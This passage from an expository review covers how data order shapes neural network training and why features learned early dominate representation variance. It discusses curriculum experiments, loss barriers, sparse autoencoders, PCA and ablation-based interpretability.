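At every checkpoint, they calculated 14 numbers from the network's weights, including the weights' average size, their variance and how strongly each layer can amplify its input. An algorithm then estimated the typical measurements of each state, and the chances of moving between states, that made the recorded sequences most probable. The fitted model assigns each checkpoint to a state, which they interpret as a phase of training. They tried 1 to 20 states, and five scored best on two standard criteria that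 penalize unnecessary states.

They fitted one such model to the 14-million-parameter runs from all four orders together. The runs went through the same sequence of phases in every order and differed only in how long they spent in each one, although the model could have included a separate state for a phase that appeared in only one order. Runs with the frequency order spent more time in the second phase, and runs with the age-of-acquisition and verb-variation orders spent more in the third.

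On this evidence, sorting the data changes the timing of training more than its overall course. But only the smallest model was tested, and the 14 measurements are averages over the whole network, so they can't show whether a particular skill or attention head developed differently. All the runs also used the same learning-rate schedule, which could by itself make the weights grow at similar times.

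### More stable training, mainly in small models

Elgaar and Amiri measured stability in two ways. The gradient noise scale compares the disagreement between batches with the slope they have in common:

noise scale = total variance of the slopes across batches / squared length of the average slope

In the models with 14 to 70 million parameters, it tended to be higher with the random order than with the sorted ones, especially late in training.

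The other measure concerns the output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model, this layer has too few dimensions to represent all the distributions that language requires. Late in training, a few directions can come to dominate it. If the layer has r directions and direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of their total strength, then

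singular entropy = sum of pᵢ × log(r × pᵢ)

With four directions, this number is 0 if all are equally strong and about 1.39 if one has all the strength. In models of up to 160 million parameters, the random order led to a sharp late rise in this number, while the loss, which had been improving, got worse. The late rise did not occur with the sorted orders.

The orders looked similar up to 60 billion tokens, so shorter experiments would not have shown the difference. The difference also depended on model size. It had largely disappeared at 410 million parameters, and Elgaar and Amiri don't treat their 1-billion-parameter runs as evidence of a lasting advantage. Sorting seems to have helped mainly where a model was too small for the amount of text it was trained on.

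They also trained a 31-million-parameter model on the verb-variation order in reverse. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower than with the original order for most of training, and the original order's late advantage over random order disappeared. Singular entropy rose earlier and higher than in the original run, but still ended well below the random run. Since sorting in either direction limited the late rise in entropy, learning easy text first can't be the whole explanation for the smaller rise.

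### Selective gains and losses

Elgaar and Amiri also tested grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark that measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Averaged over the five model sizes up to 410 million parameters, ordering the data by verb variation improved accuracy by about 9 percentage points on questions and clauses with a displaced object, such as "what Anna bought". The gain was largest in the models with 14 to 70 million parameters and absent at 410 million.

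The largest loss they report is about 14 points, for the frequency order on superlative quantifiers. These are phrases such as "at least five", which fit some sentences and not others. Their published scores, in percent, are less tidy than the average suggests:

| Order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.9 | 63.1 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 | 76.3 |
| Word frequency | 35.5 | 62.6 | 43.8 | 80.5 | 89.1 | 62.3 |
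| Verb variation | 31.4 | 47.4 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 86.6 | 62.9 |
| Age of acquisition | 26.3 | 75.1 | 65.6 | 87.6 | 81.7 | 67.3 |

The frequency order did much worse than random order at three model sizes, about as well at 31 million parameters and slightly better at 410 million. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that the frequency order harmed this skill because so much of its early text was code and templates, with little ordinary language to show how quantifiers work. But the verb-variation order lost almost as much on average, so the cause may be something the sorted orders share. Elgaar and Amiri trained extra seeds only for the two smallest sizes, so some of the variation may also be chance.

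A deeper problem with attributing any of these effects to difficulty is that sorting the Pile by any of the scores also changes when each of its many sources appears. In the frequency order, much of the text from GitHub and Stack Exchange comes early, medical abstracts cluster near the middle, and general web pages come late. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of difficulty from those of the changing mixture of sources. They suggest sorting the samples within each source, which would keep the mixture constant.

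### Early damage and forked runs

Evidence from image networks suggests that the order of the data can make a lasting difference, even if sorting mostly changes the pace of training. In 2019 Achille and colleagues reported that networks have critical learning periods. As Barez and colleagues summarize the result, degrading the data early in training caused permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. This intervention is more drastic than reordering because it changes the quality of the data as well as their timing. But the networks did not recover even after they went back to good data.

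A forked run is a more general way to test for path dependence. Researchers take one checkpoint, continue training from it two or more times with a single difference, such as the order of the batches, and compare the results. They often make the comparison by measuring the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. Every point on the line is a network with weights

α × weights of network 1 + (1 − α) × weights of network 2

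where α runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is then

barrier = highest loss on the line − average loss of the two networks

The two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. In 2020 Frankle and colleagues forked training runs at different times and gave the branches different random batches. Branches from an early fork could end with a barrier between them, while branches from a later fork tended to end linearly connected, so the general region where training would finish was largely settled by then.

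Two networks can behave identically even when there is a barrier between them. For example, if a linear network multiplies its input by v and then by w, and the correct output equals the input, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the right answer every time. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. For inputs with variance 1, the loss there is 1, so the barrier is also 1.

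Larger networks have similar symmetries, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Barez and colleagues report a conjecture that two networks work by different mechanisms if a barrier remains between them after accounting for such swaps. They add that the absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee the same mechanisms.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found that a far smaller difference than a new data order can be enough to make two networks diverge. They trained pairs of networks to classify the small photographs of CIFAR10, using the same starting weights and batches for both, and at some point changed one network's weights by an amount of size 10⁻⁷. An early change left the two networks with a large barrier between them and disagreeing on many test images, while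 after a later change they stayed close together. The dividing point was around step 2,500 for the VGG-16 architecture and between about steps 100 and 500 for ResNet-20.

After this point the networks continued to learn, but within narrower limits. Zhou and colleagues tracked the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one example would change the output for another. The table changed a lot early in training, with no obvious pattern. Later it kept changing but stayed close to one direction.

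Networks are most sensitive to their training data early on, which makes curriculum experiments harder to interpret. A new order changes the data from the first step, so the final weights would probably differ even if the order had no special merit. Another random shuffle would change them too. To credit a curriculum with an effect, researchers have to compare several runs that use it with several that use random orders, and check that the two groups differ more from each other than the runs within each group do.

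### Repeating one shuffle

When a network passes through its data many times, researchers usually reshuffle the data before each pass. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) claims that reshuffling discards a training signal. Each batch affects the slope of the next, according to the formula for the slope after a previous step. These effects can add up if the order stays fixed, but they point in different directions and largely cancel if the order changes at random in every pass. Over 10,000 steps, equal effects in the same direction add up to 10,000 times a single effect, while equal effects in random directions typically add up to only about 100 times.

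LeDoux tested this on the same kind of task as the grokking experiments, addition modulo a prime number, here 9,973. A two-layer transformer trained on 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible questions, in four different orders:

| Order of the examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same order in every pass | 99.5% correct on new questions after 487 passes |
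| One random shuffle, same order in every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| A new random shuffle for every pass | 0.3% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted by the correct answer, same order in every pass | no better than chance |

In the table, the reshuffled network memorized its training questions without learning to add, which suggests that the order of the data determines what the network learns. But LeDoux ran the reshuffled version with only one seed, compared with six for each of the first two orders. With more passes or different settings, the reshuffled network might also have learned to add.

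The best evidence that the order left a trace in the network comes from how it represented numbers, not from that comparison. Like the network in the grokking experiments, LeDoux's successful networks represented numbers as angles that turn at particular frequencies. With the sorted order based on 99, the strongest frequency in the network's representation of its inputs was 101 for all six seeds. At that frequency, adding 99 to a number rotates its angle by 101 × 99 / 9,973 turns, or almost exactly one. Successive first numbers in that order are often 99 apart, so they have nearly the same angle. That spacing comes from the order of the examples, not their content, and it determined which frequency became the strongest.

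LeDoux also reports that about 85% of the length of the summed slope in each pass depends on the order of the examples. That figure is a poor measure of useful information, because it was 87% when the examples were reshuffled.

In easier conditions, order had a much smaller effect, changing when a network learned to add but not whether it did. For addition modulo 97, with about a quarter of all questions in the training data, a one-layer network learned to add with every order LeDoux compared, which did not include the one sorted by answer. Over five seeds, it took 230 passes with a fixed random shuffle and 253 with reshuffling. With a weaker penalty on large weights, it took 1,206 and 1,776 passes respectively.

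LeDoux concedes that the task may be unusually favourable. Almost any fixed order of the numbers contains some periodic pattern, and modular addition has a periodic solution. Other tasks may have no connection between the order and the answer. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026, although LeDoux has released the code and says anyone can check the main results on one graphics processor in under 36 hours.

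The claim also doesn't directly apply to most language-model pretraining, which passes through the data only once and so has no order to repeat.

### How shared phases can lead to different networks

The shared phases and the early sensitivity are compatible because they concern different levels of detail in training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes a network's fine-grained behaviour during training, such as the exact values of its weights, from coarser behaviour, such as how fast it converges. The fine detail can be unpredictable while the coarse pattern is regular. One of the paper's examples of sensitivity is a ball on the ridge of a roof. A tiny push decides which side it rolls down, but if both sides have the same slope, it takes the same time to reach the ground either way.

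The linear network with weights v and w behaves similarly. If one run starts with both weights at 0.03 and another with both at −0.03, their losses and weight magnitudes match at every step, so both runs plateau and then improve rapidly at the same time. But they end near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) respectively, with a loss barrier of 1 between them.

In LeDoux's experiment, the two networks that learned to add built their solutions from different frequencies and reached the same accuracy. Real networks can also differ in their behaviour. The PolyPythias runs improved on a common timetable but answered different questions correctly. So a stable sequence of phases is a reason to expect another run to improve in a similar way, but little reason to expect the same components to be responsible.

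It is unclear how far this reconciliation applies to large language models. The evidence for early sensitivity comes mostly from image networks trained for many passes over a small dataset, and the sorting experiment found shared phases in a language model with 14 million parameters. None of these experiments measured both the phases and the loss barriers in the same language-model runs.

### Changing the mixture late in training

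Developers of large models more often change the data mixture in stages than sort individual examples. Elgaar and Amiri cite Llama 3, whose developers adjusted the mixture during training, and OLMo 2, which had a long general stage followed by a shorter one with more high-quality text. These changes are meant to improve the final model, but they usually also increase the total amount of high-quality text, so any improvement might come mostly from the text itself rather than from when it appeared.

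*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tests raising the share of curated text in the last 10% of a small language model's training under two learning-rate schedules. In the cosine schedule, the rate falls gradually along a cosine curve. In the warmup-stable-decay schedule, it rises briefly, stays constant for most of training and then falls during the last 10%. The change gave the best benchmark score, 38.1, with the warmup-stable-decay schedule, but made the score slightly worse with the cosine schedule. The report conjectures that the model needed time to adapt to the new mixture and that the cosine schedule's learning rate was by then too low. If both schedules fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, the cosine schedule is at about 0.00012 when the last 10% begins, while the other is still at 0.001.

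*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests timing more cleanly by retraining models with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time, which keeps the amount of that data constant. The position changed the final loss. The best position was not always the end, and it depended on the learning-rate schedule and other settings. The paper gives a way to predict the best position and uses it to place data for a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also suggests that the very end of training may be a poor place for the best data when the learning rate falls to zero.

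*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) states the practical conclusion in its title. The same problem makes the sorting experiments harder to interpret, because the Pythia learning rate falls during training. When Elgaar and Amiri moved a sample from the beginning to the end, they also reduced the size of the step the model took on it.

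## Why features learned early take up more of a network's internal activity

Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still differ in how much of their internal activity each feature accounts for. Part of this difference comes from the order in which they learned the features. This matters for explaining networks because many standard tools focus on the internal activity that varies most.

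### Measuring a feature's share of the activity

A layer's activity changes from one input to the next. To find out how much of this variation goes along with a particular feature, Lampinen and colleagues use linear regression to predict the activity of every neuron in the layer from the feature's value. They then calculate

representation variance = 1 − (average squared prediction error / average squared distance from the mean activity)

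This is the R² of the regression. It is 1 if the feature's value completely determines the layer's activity and 0 if it doesn't help predict it.

A made-up layer of five neurons shows what this number measures. Neuron E is 6 when the easy feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neuron H is 2 when the hard feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. The other three neurons respond only to noise, and each has a variance of 2. Each feature is 1 half the time, so E has a variance of 9, H has a variance of 1, and the total variance is 16. One output of the network reads E and the other reads H.

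| | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| Representation variance | 9/16 = 56% | 1/16 = 6% |
| Accuracy of a probe that reads the feature from the layer | 100% | 100% |
| Network's accuracy on the feature after its neuron is set to 0 | 50% | 50% |

The second row measures decodability. A probe predicts the feature from the activity, the reverse of the regression. It can succeed whenever the feature's two values produce distinguishable activity, however small the difference. Decodability also doesn't show that training produced the representation. In the experiment with bit strings, a linear probe decoded the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

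The third row measures causal importance, or how much the output depends on the representation. Ablating either neuron leaves the network guessing on one feature, so the two are equally important even though one varies nine times as much as the other.

### The two-feature experiment

Lampinen and colleagues trained their four-layer network on 4,096 strings, using ten different seeds, and measured representation variance in the last layer before the output. The networks answered perfectly on new strings for both features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later perspective article on the same experiments, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%.

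The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, and it grew especially fast while they were learning the hard feature. Growth can continue after accuracy is perfect because the training loss still falls as correct answers become more confident. This doesn't explain why the growth was especially fast while the networks were learning the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues describe a cooperative pressure between the two features but don't identify its mechanism.

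The same thing happened in individual neurons. In one network, the neurons that eventually carried the most information about the hard feature had at first carried the most about the easy one. Their response to the easy feature also grew as the network learned the hard one, and most of them still responded more strongly to the easy feature than to the hard one.

The paper's main text gives the string length as 32 bits, while its appendix gives 64. According to the appendix, the main experiments repeated the easy bit four times, to match the number of bits that determine the hard feature. Repetition makes the easy feature more available, but it isn't the main cause of the gap, since networks that received only one copy of the bit showed the same pattern with a slightly smaller gap.

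### Separating order from complexity

The network learns the easy feature first because it is easy, so this experiment alone can't show whether the gap comes from learning order or from complexity. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained networks on one feature until the networks had learned it, then added the other.

Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two features' shares of the network's internal activity, while training on the easy feature first changed little, since the network learns it first anyway. Order therefore has an effect of its own, which makes the representations path dependent. But order doesn't explain the whole gap, because the easy feature's share overtook the hard feature's soon after training on the easy feature began.

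The rest of the gap may come from the number of ways to represent a hard feature. The smallest parity, XOR, already has more than one. The table shows two small networks that compute it with different pairs of neurons:

| X, Y | XOR | Network 1: neurons for "X or Y" and "X and Y" | Network 2: neurons for "only X" and "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
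| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Network 1 subtracts its second neuron from its first, and network 2 adds its two neurons together. Both always get the right answer. The neurons are used only to compute XOR, yet the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance in either pair. In network 1, for example, XOR is 0 in both the first and last rows, but the activity in those rows is completely different. By contrast, when a neuron copies a single bit, that bit explains all of the neuron's variance.

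To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the value of the hard feature in the regression with a label for each of the 16 combinations of W, X, Y and Z. Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these labels, so the regression accounts for the variance from every intermediate step that depends only on those bits. In the XOR example, labels for the four combinations of X and Y would explain 100% of the variance in both networks.

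When the networks had learned both features at once, a large gap remained even by this more generous measure. The gap disappeared only when the networks had also learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature scored slightly higher than the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning order and the variety of possible representations together explain the gap.

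This conclusion needs some caution because the 16 labels also explain activity unrelated to computing the parity. Before any training, they already explained more of the variance than the easy feature did. That can't be the only reason the gap disappeared, because a large gap remained with the same labels when the network learned the features together. But the unrelated activity makes the exact size of each contribution uncertain. Training on the hard feature first also gives it a period without competition, so the experiment changes more than the order.

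### How common a feature is, and where the answer goes

Besides order and complexity, how common a feature is also affects how much representation variance it explains. In another experiment, the networks learned two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind had the value 1 in 50% of the examples, and the other in only 10%. The networks again got all four right, but the rarer features explained less variance than equally difficult common ones.

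Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more updates and are therefore learned earlier. Some of the difference is simple arithmetic, however. If a feature is present in a fraction p of the examples and its presence changes the activity by a distance D, then

variance due to the feature = p × (1 − p) × D²

A feature present in half the examples contributes a variance of 0.25 × D², while one present in a tenth contributes 0.09 × D². The rarer feature would contribute 36% as much variance even if the network represented both in the same way.

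The team also trained small transformers to answer eight questions, one after another, about a string of 40 letters. These transformers had an encoder, which reads the string, and a decoder, which produces the answers. The order of the questions varied randomly across 128 datasets. Features that the model had to report earlier generally explained more variance in the decoder's last layer, but the order made little difference in the encoder.

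With English sentences, the number of possible values a feature had also mattered. The identity of the noun in a given role, which has many possible values, explained much more of the decoder's activity than whether that noun was singular or plural.

When the transformers learned the features about letters one at a time, the effect of learning order appeared weaker than in the simpler networks, at least in the decoder's last layer. The ranking of the features in the encoder hardly changed after the first few were learned, but in the decoder each new feature interfered with the earlier ones, and the differences between the features shifted over training.

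### Principal components

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much of the variation in a network's activity they explain, so researchers often keep only the first few components to simplify the network or plot its activity.

In the invented layer, the first component is neuron E, the next three are the noise neurons, and H comes last. Keeping the first four components would preserve 15/16 (94%) of the variance but lose the hard feature entirely.

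Lampinen and colleagues found a similar result in one of their trained networks. Keeping the top two components was enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

Adding easy features made the hard one more difficult to see. In the plotted networks, the hard feature appeared on the third component with one easy feature, on the fourth with two, and on the fifth or sixth with three or four. A plot of the first two components would have shown neat clusters in every case but no sign of the hard feature. t-SNE, a nonlinear plotting method, did better with one easy feature, but with four the hard feature was difficult to spot there too.

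This could explain a 2023 result by Friedman and colleagues, who simplified transformers by keeping only the top components of some of their internal activity. The simplified models stayed accurate on familiar kinds of data but failed on harder tests. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that those tests may depend on complex features with little variance.

### Comparing two networks

Neurons in different networks don't correspond to one another, so researchers often compare networks indirectly. In representational similarity analysis, they calculate the distance between each network's activity patterns for every pair of inputs, then correlate the two networks' distances. Neuroscientists use the same method to compare networks with brains.

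The two XOR networks show how this can go wrong. Network 1 has identical activity for the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0, while network 2 puts these two the furthest apart. For 0, 0 and 1, 1 it is the other way round. The table adds a third network that simply copies X and Y into its two neurons:

| Networks compared | Correlation between their distances |
|---|---|
| XOR network 1 and XOR network 2 | −0.79 |
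| XOR network 1 and the copying network | −0.32 |
| XOR network 2 and the copying network | −0.32 |

Each XOR network looks more like the copying network than like the other XOR network, even though the copying network doesn't compute XOR. Having only four inputs exaggerates the effect.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of misranking in trained networks. Networks that computed only parities looked less similar to one another than to networks that computed only easy features. A network that had learned one easy and one hard feature looked very similar to a network trained only on the easy one, and very different from one trained only on the hard one. Replacing ordinary distance with cosine distance, which does not depend on the overall strength of the activity, did not correct the misranking.

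In their 2025 perspective, the team suggests that this might help explain why very different AI models match brain activity about equally well, because the simplest features could dominate all the models' representations. They don't test this idea on brain data.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions by reducing the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activity. Lampinen and colleagues inferred in 2024 that such methods will tend to favour features with high variance and may miss others that matter to the computation, but they did not train an autoencoder to test this. In the invented layer, an autoencoder that rebuilt everything except neuron H would explain 94% of the variance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some autoencoders optimize the effect on the model's behaviour,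 so the inference may not apply to them.

Later research supports parts of the inference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well and still miss most of the true features, though this result doesn't show that the missing features were complex or learned late.

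Making the variances equal, which statisticians call whitening, should help if unequal variance is the problem. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened activity from two language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, before giving it to the autoencoders. The share of variance explained fell by about 5%, while accuracy improved by about 7% on a test of whether a single learned feature can identify a property of the text. Two other measures of how cleanly the features separate concepts improved greatly in one autoencoder design but not significantly in the other.

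This is only a partial test, because Sarawatula and Klindt converted the rebuilt activity back to its original scale before calculating the error. High-variance directions therefore still counted for more in training. Removing that weighting, however, would give more weight to some low-variance directions that are just noise.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) give the clearest evidence that one high-variance direction can mislead researchers. They trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction accounted for at least 70% of the variance, and in one model it accounted for 99.9%. A few extremely large activation values, which models use to create attention sinks, caused this.

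If this direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

error in all other directions ≈ reported error / (1 − w)

With w = 0.9, the error outside the main direction is ten times the reported error. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

The dominant direction also distorted rankings of features by ablation effect. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction by combining dozens of features that each point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. Ablating one of these features upsets the cancellation and harms the model, so the feature looks important. But each training run of the autoencoder finds a different set. In the five most affected models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no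 counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

Delisle and Tan's remedy was to remove the main direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In Qwen, this reduced the unexplained variance outside that direction by about a third. A simpler remedy, which needs no retraining, is to leave out of the ranking any features that point partly along the main direction. In a test on Pythia 1.4B that used five top-ranked features to switch a sentence between "is" and "are", this raised the success rate from 0% to 32%.

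So variance can mislead researchers about importance in real language models. But these results don't concern learning order. The dominant direction comes from massive activations, and the study didn't test whether the features hidden behind that direction were the ones the models learned last.

### Steering

Lampinen and colleagues steered the network by adding a fixed pattern to its activity. For each feature, the pattern was the difference between the activity their regression predicted with the feature present and with it absent. By adding or subtracting multiples of this pattern, they could flip the network's answer about either feature on every string without changing its answer about the other. Only an extremely large change along the hard feature's direction affected the answer about the easy feature. Both representations therefore control the output, which a correlation alone could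 not have shown.

Flipping the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping the easy one. In the invented layer, if the outputs switch halfway between a neuron's two values, E has to move by more than 3 and H by more than 1. Adding 2 to each neuron's value would therefore flip the hard answer from 0 to 1 but leave the easy one unchanged. A researcher who compared changes of equal size might conclude that the hard feature had more influence on the output, but might conclude the opposite from representation variance. The size of the change needed gives some indication of how robust each answer is to disturbances in the activity, but the network relies on both features completely.

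### From variance to importance

The results suggest that rankings from several common methods can mislead researchers about which features matter most, and not only for bit strings. These methods give priority to features with high representation variance, which depends partly on how complex a feature is and when the network learned it, even among features that matter equally to the output.

Principal component analysis favours high-variance features by definition, and autoencoders that minimize squared error favour them because of that loss. Ablation and steering don't, because they test a feature's effect directly. But as the 2025 perspective points out, researchers have to choose what to ablate, and they often choose candidates that a variance-based analysis has already found. If that analysis missed a feature, even a careful ablation of the others won't reveal it. A strong intervention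 on one feature can also overwhelm the effect of another, so that the first looks like the only cause.

Ignoring variance and giving every direction equal weight would not help much. The bit-string network's last hidden layer has 64 neurons, but the network has only two outputs, each based on one weighted sum of those neurons. At most two independent directions in the layer can therefore affect the answers, and most of the weight would go to the other 62, which have no effect on them.

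The claim that variance reflects learning order and complexity is less secure, because the relationship depends on the architecture and training. The gap in variance was larger when the bit-string network was deeper or had smaller starting weights, while the number of neurons per layer made little difference. Under some conditions the gap reversed.

### Where the pattern reverses

One exception involves image networks trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of a single object. The networks learned colour, the easiest feature, first and took longest to learn shape. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance in internal activity, as expected. In residual networks, which have extra connections that carry each block's input forward unchanged, colour dominated briefly early in training, but shape then overtook it and explained the most.

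The extra connections may interact with the need to combine information from a large area to recognize a shape. But adding similar connections to the bit-string network did not reverse its preference, so the connections alone can't explain the reversal. The content of the images also mattered. When the picture contained two additional objects that the residual network had to ignore, colour and texture again explained more variance than shape.

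The other exception involves dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Without dropout, the bit-string network favoured the easy feature with every optimizer the team tried. An optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into weight changes. With moderate dropout, the network still favoured the easy feature under plain gradient descent, but it slightly favoured the hard one under Adam, a widely used optimizer.

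This reversal appeared only at the end of training. The easy feature still dominated when the network was already 90 to 95% accurate on the hard one. The transformers that classified letter sequences kept their biases even with dropout and full training. Lampinen and colleagues therefore expect large models, which rarely train to full convergence, to resemble the earlier stage. This prediction is plausible, but they did not test it.

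Because of these exceptions, researchers can't infer learning order from representation variance, or correct for order by dividing the variance by a standard factor. Variance still isn't a reliable measure of importance, though. The residual networks learned all three properties of the object, so their higher variance for shape was no better a guide to what the task required than the other networks' higher variance for colour.

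### Bias or a real difference

One could object to the word "bias", because parity and copying a bit are different computations and there might be good reasons for a network to represent them differently. Differences in representation variance can also affect what a later network learns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a trained network's activity, using labels that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature, provided the predictions were reliable.

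The 2025 perspective accepts much of this but argues that, whatever the differences are called, they bias the conclusions researchers draw from methods such as principal component analysis. The easy features that these methods find are important, but it is a mistake to assume that there are no others.

The experiment that changed the training order provides a stronger reply. The features, data and final accuracy were the same whichever feature the network learned first, but the variances differed. Both networks compute parity, so its difficulty can't explain the difference between them. They may still compute it in different ways internally, but then variance is evidence of how a network represents a feature, and researchers need another measure of how much the output depends on that feature.

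In principle, variance might reveal nothing about a computation at all. The perspective's example is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version works for XOR. To hide two bits, combine each with its own random key bit by XOR:

hidden bit 1 = bit 1 XOR key 1

hidden bit 2 = bit 2 XOR key 2

XORing the hidden bits gives the XOR of the original bits, hidden by the XOR of the two keys, so anyone who has the keys can recover the correct answer. But each hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the original was, so the original bits explain none of the variance in the hidden ones. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation.

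Neural networks are unlikely to work like this. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar constraints may push networks towards simpler representations. The example shows only that a system can use features without representing them in a form that linear methods can find.

### A network trained on photographs

The experiments on representation variance used small networks and artificial data in which every feature mattered equally. In real tasks, simple features might also be more useful. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied a more realistic case, a 50-layer residual network that had learned to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. They extracted 10,000 features from the activity of its last hidden layer and gave each a score:

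complexity = 1 − average, over the network's layers, of how well a linear probe can read the feature

A feature that a probe can read throughout the network, such as the colour of the sky, has a low complexity score. Whiskers and insect legs, which become readable only near the end, have high scores. The simple features mostly passed through the network's skip connections with little change, while the complex ones formed gradually over many layers.

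Fel and colleagues measured when the network learned each feature by calculating a similar average over the 90 epochs of training. Complex features tended to become readable later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between the complexity and timing scores. This agrees with the simplicity bias found in smaller networks, but complexity leaves much of the timing unexplained.

Fel and colleagues measured a feature's importance by how much it typically added to or subtracted from the score of a class. After the first epoch, importance had no clear relationship with complexity. By the end of training, simpler features tended to be more important. The most important 1% of features also became simpler during training, in that probes could read them from earlier layers. They compare this to sedimentation.

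In this network, a method that favours simple features would often have picked out important ones. Variance may therefore usually be a better guide than it appears in the bit-string experiment, where the features were equally important. The 2025 perspective cites the ImageNet study as evidence of similar biases in larger models, but the study measured importance, not representation variance, so it doesn't show that simple features had more variance than their importance justified. Fel and colleagues also found their 10,000 features by fitting a dictionary that reconstructs the layer's activity. If such methods overlook low-variance features, their sample could be missing the complex features most relevant to this question.

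Language models with public checkpoints allow a more direct test. Researchers could measure when many skills emerge during training, then measure how much variance the corresponding features account for in the final model's representations and what effect ablating them has. If learning order has the same effect in these models as in the bit-string network, features that emerged earlier should account for more variance than later ones with the same ablation effect.

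## Attributing behaviour to components: what the training history adds and what it cannot

Representation variance depends partly on when a network learned a feature, so it is an unreliable guide to what the network relies on. Ablation tests that reliance more directly, but some researchers argue that even a careful ablation can mislead someone who knows only the finished network and not how its parts developed.

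Naomi Saphra made this argument in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in the online magazine The Gradient. The title is her name for the habit of studying a model's final state without considering how it developed.

### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that a structure can remain after it stops being useful. Saphra compares such structures to the human tailbone. She adds that others may never have been useful and may be side effects of training.

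The second premise is that a single checkpoint doesn't show where a structure came from. Three components could respond identically to the same inputs even if the network needs one now, needed another only early in training, and never needed the third.

Third, causal tests on the finished network don't always tell these cases apart. In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. Removing the neuron might disrupt many things just because it interacts strongly with the rest of the model, even if it was never responsible for French.

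If all three premises are true, a researcher who analyzes only the final network can be wrong about what its components do. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, draw the same conclusion.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on the third. An invented network shows how far that premise holds. The network answers "yes" when the sum of three components' contributions is above 0. Component S contributes +1 when the right answer is yes and −1 when it is no. Component L, left over from early training, contributes +3 if the input contains a comma and −3 if it doesn't. Component C developed later and cancels L by contributing the opposite. Half of the inputs contain a comma, whether the right answer is yes or no.

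| What the researcher ablates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| S only | 50% |
| L only | 50% |
| C only | 50% |
| L and C | 100% |

All three components look equally important when ablated one at a time, although L and C have nothing to do with the answer. Replacing L's contribution with its average, which is 0, gives the same misleading result. But ablating L and C together exposes the mistake and requires no knowledge of the training history.

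So the third premise is true of single ablations but not of every causal test on a finished network. In practice, it is hard to know which combination to test. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and far more groups of three or four. Checkpoints could narrow the search, for example by showing that C began to grow only after L had formed.

### Two networks with identical weights

A thought experiment helps show what training history can and can't establish. Suppose two networks have exactly the same weights, and each contains components P and Q from the first ablation example, which both track odd sums. P developed before Q in the first network and after Q in the second.

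Both networks produce the same activations and outputs for every input, and every ablation has the same effect on both. Any statement about what P computes now, or what removing it would do, is therefore true of both networks or of neither. If the optimizer's running averages are also the same, further training on the same data will change both networks in the same way.

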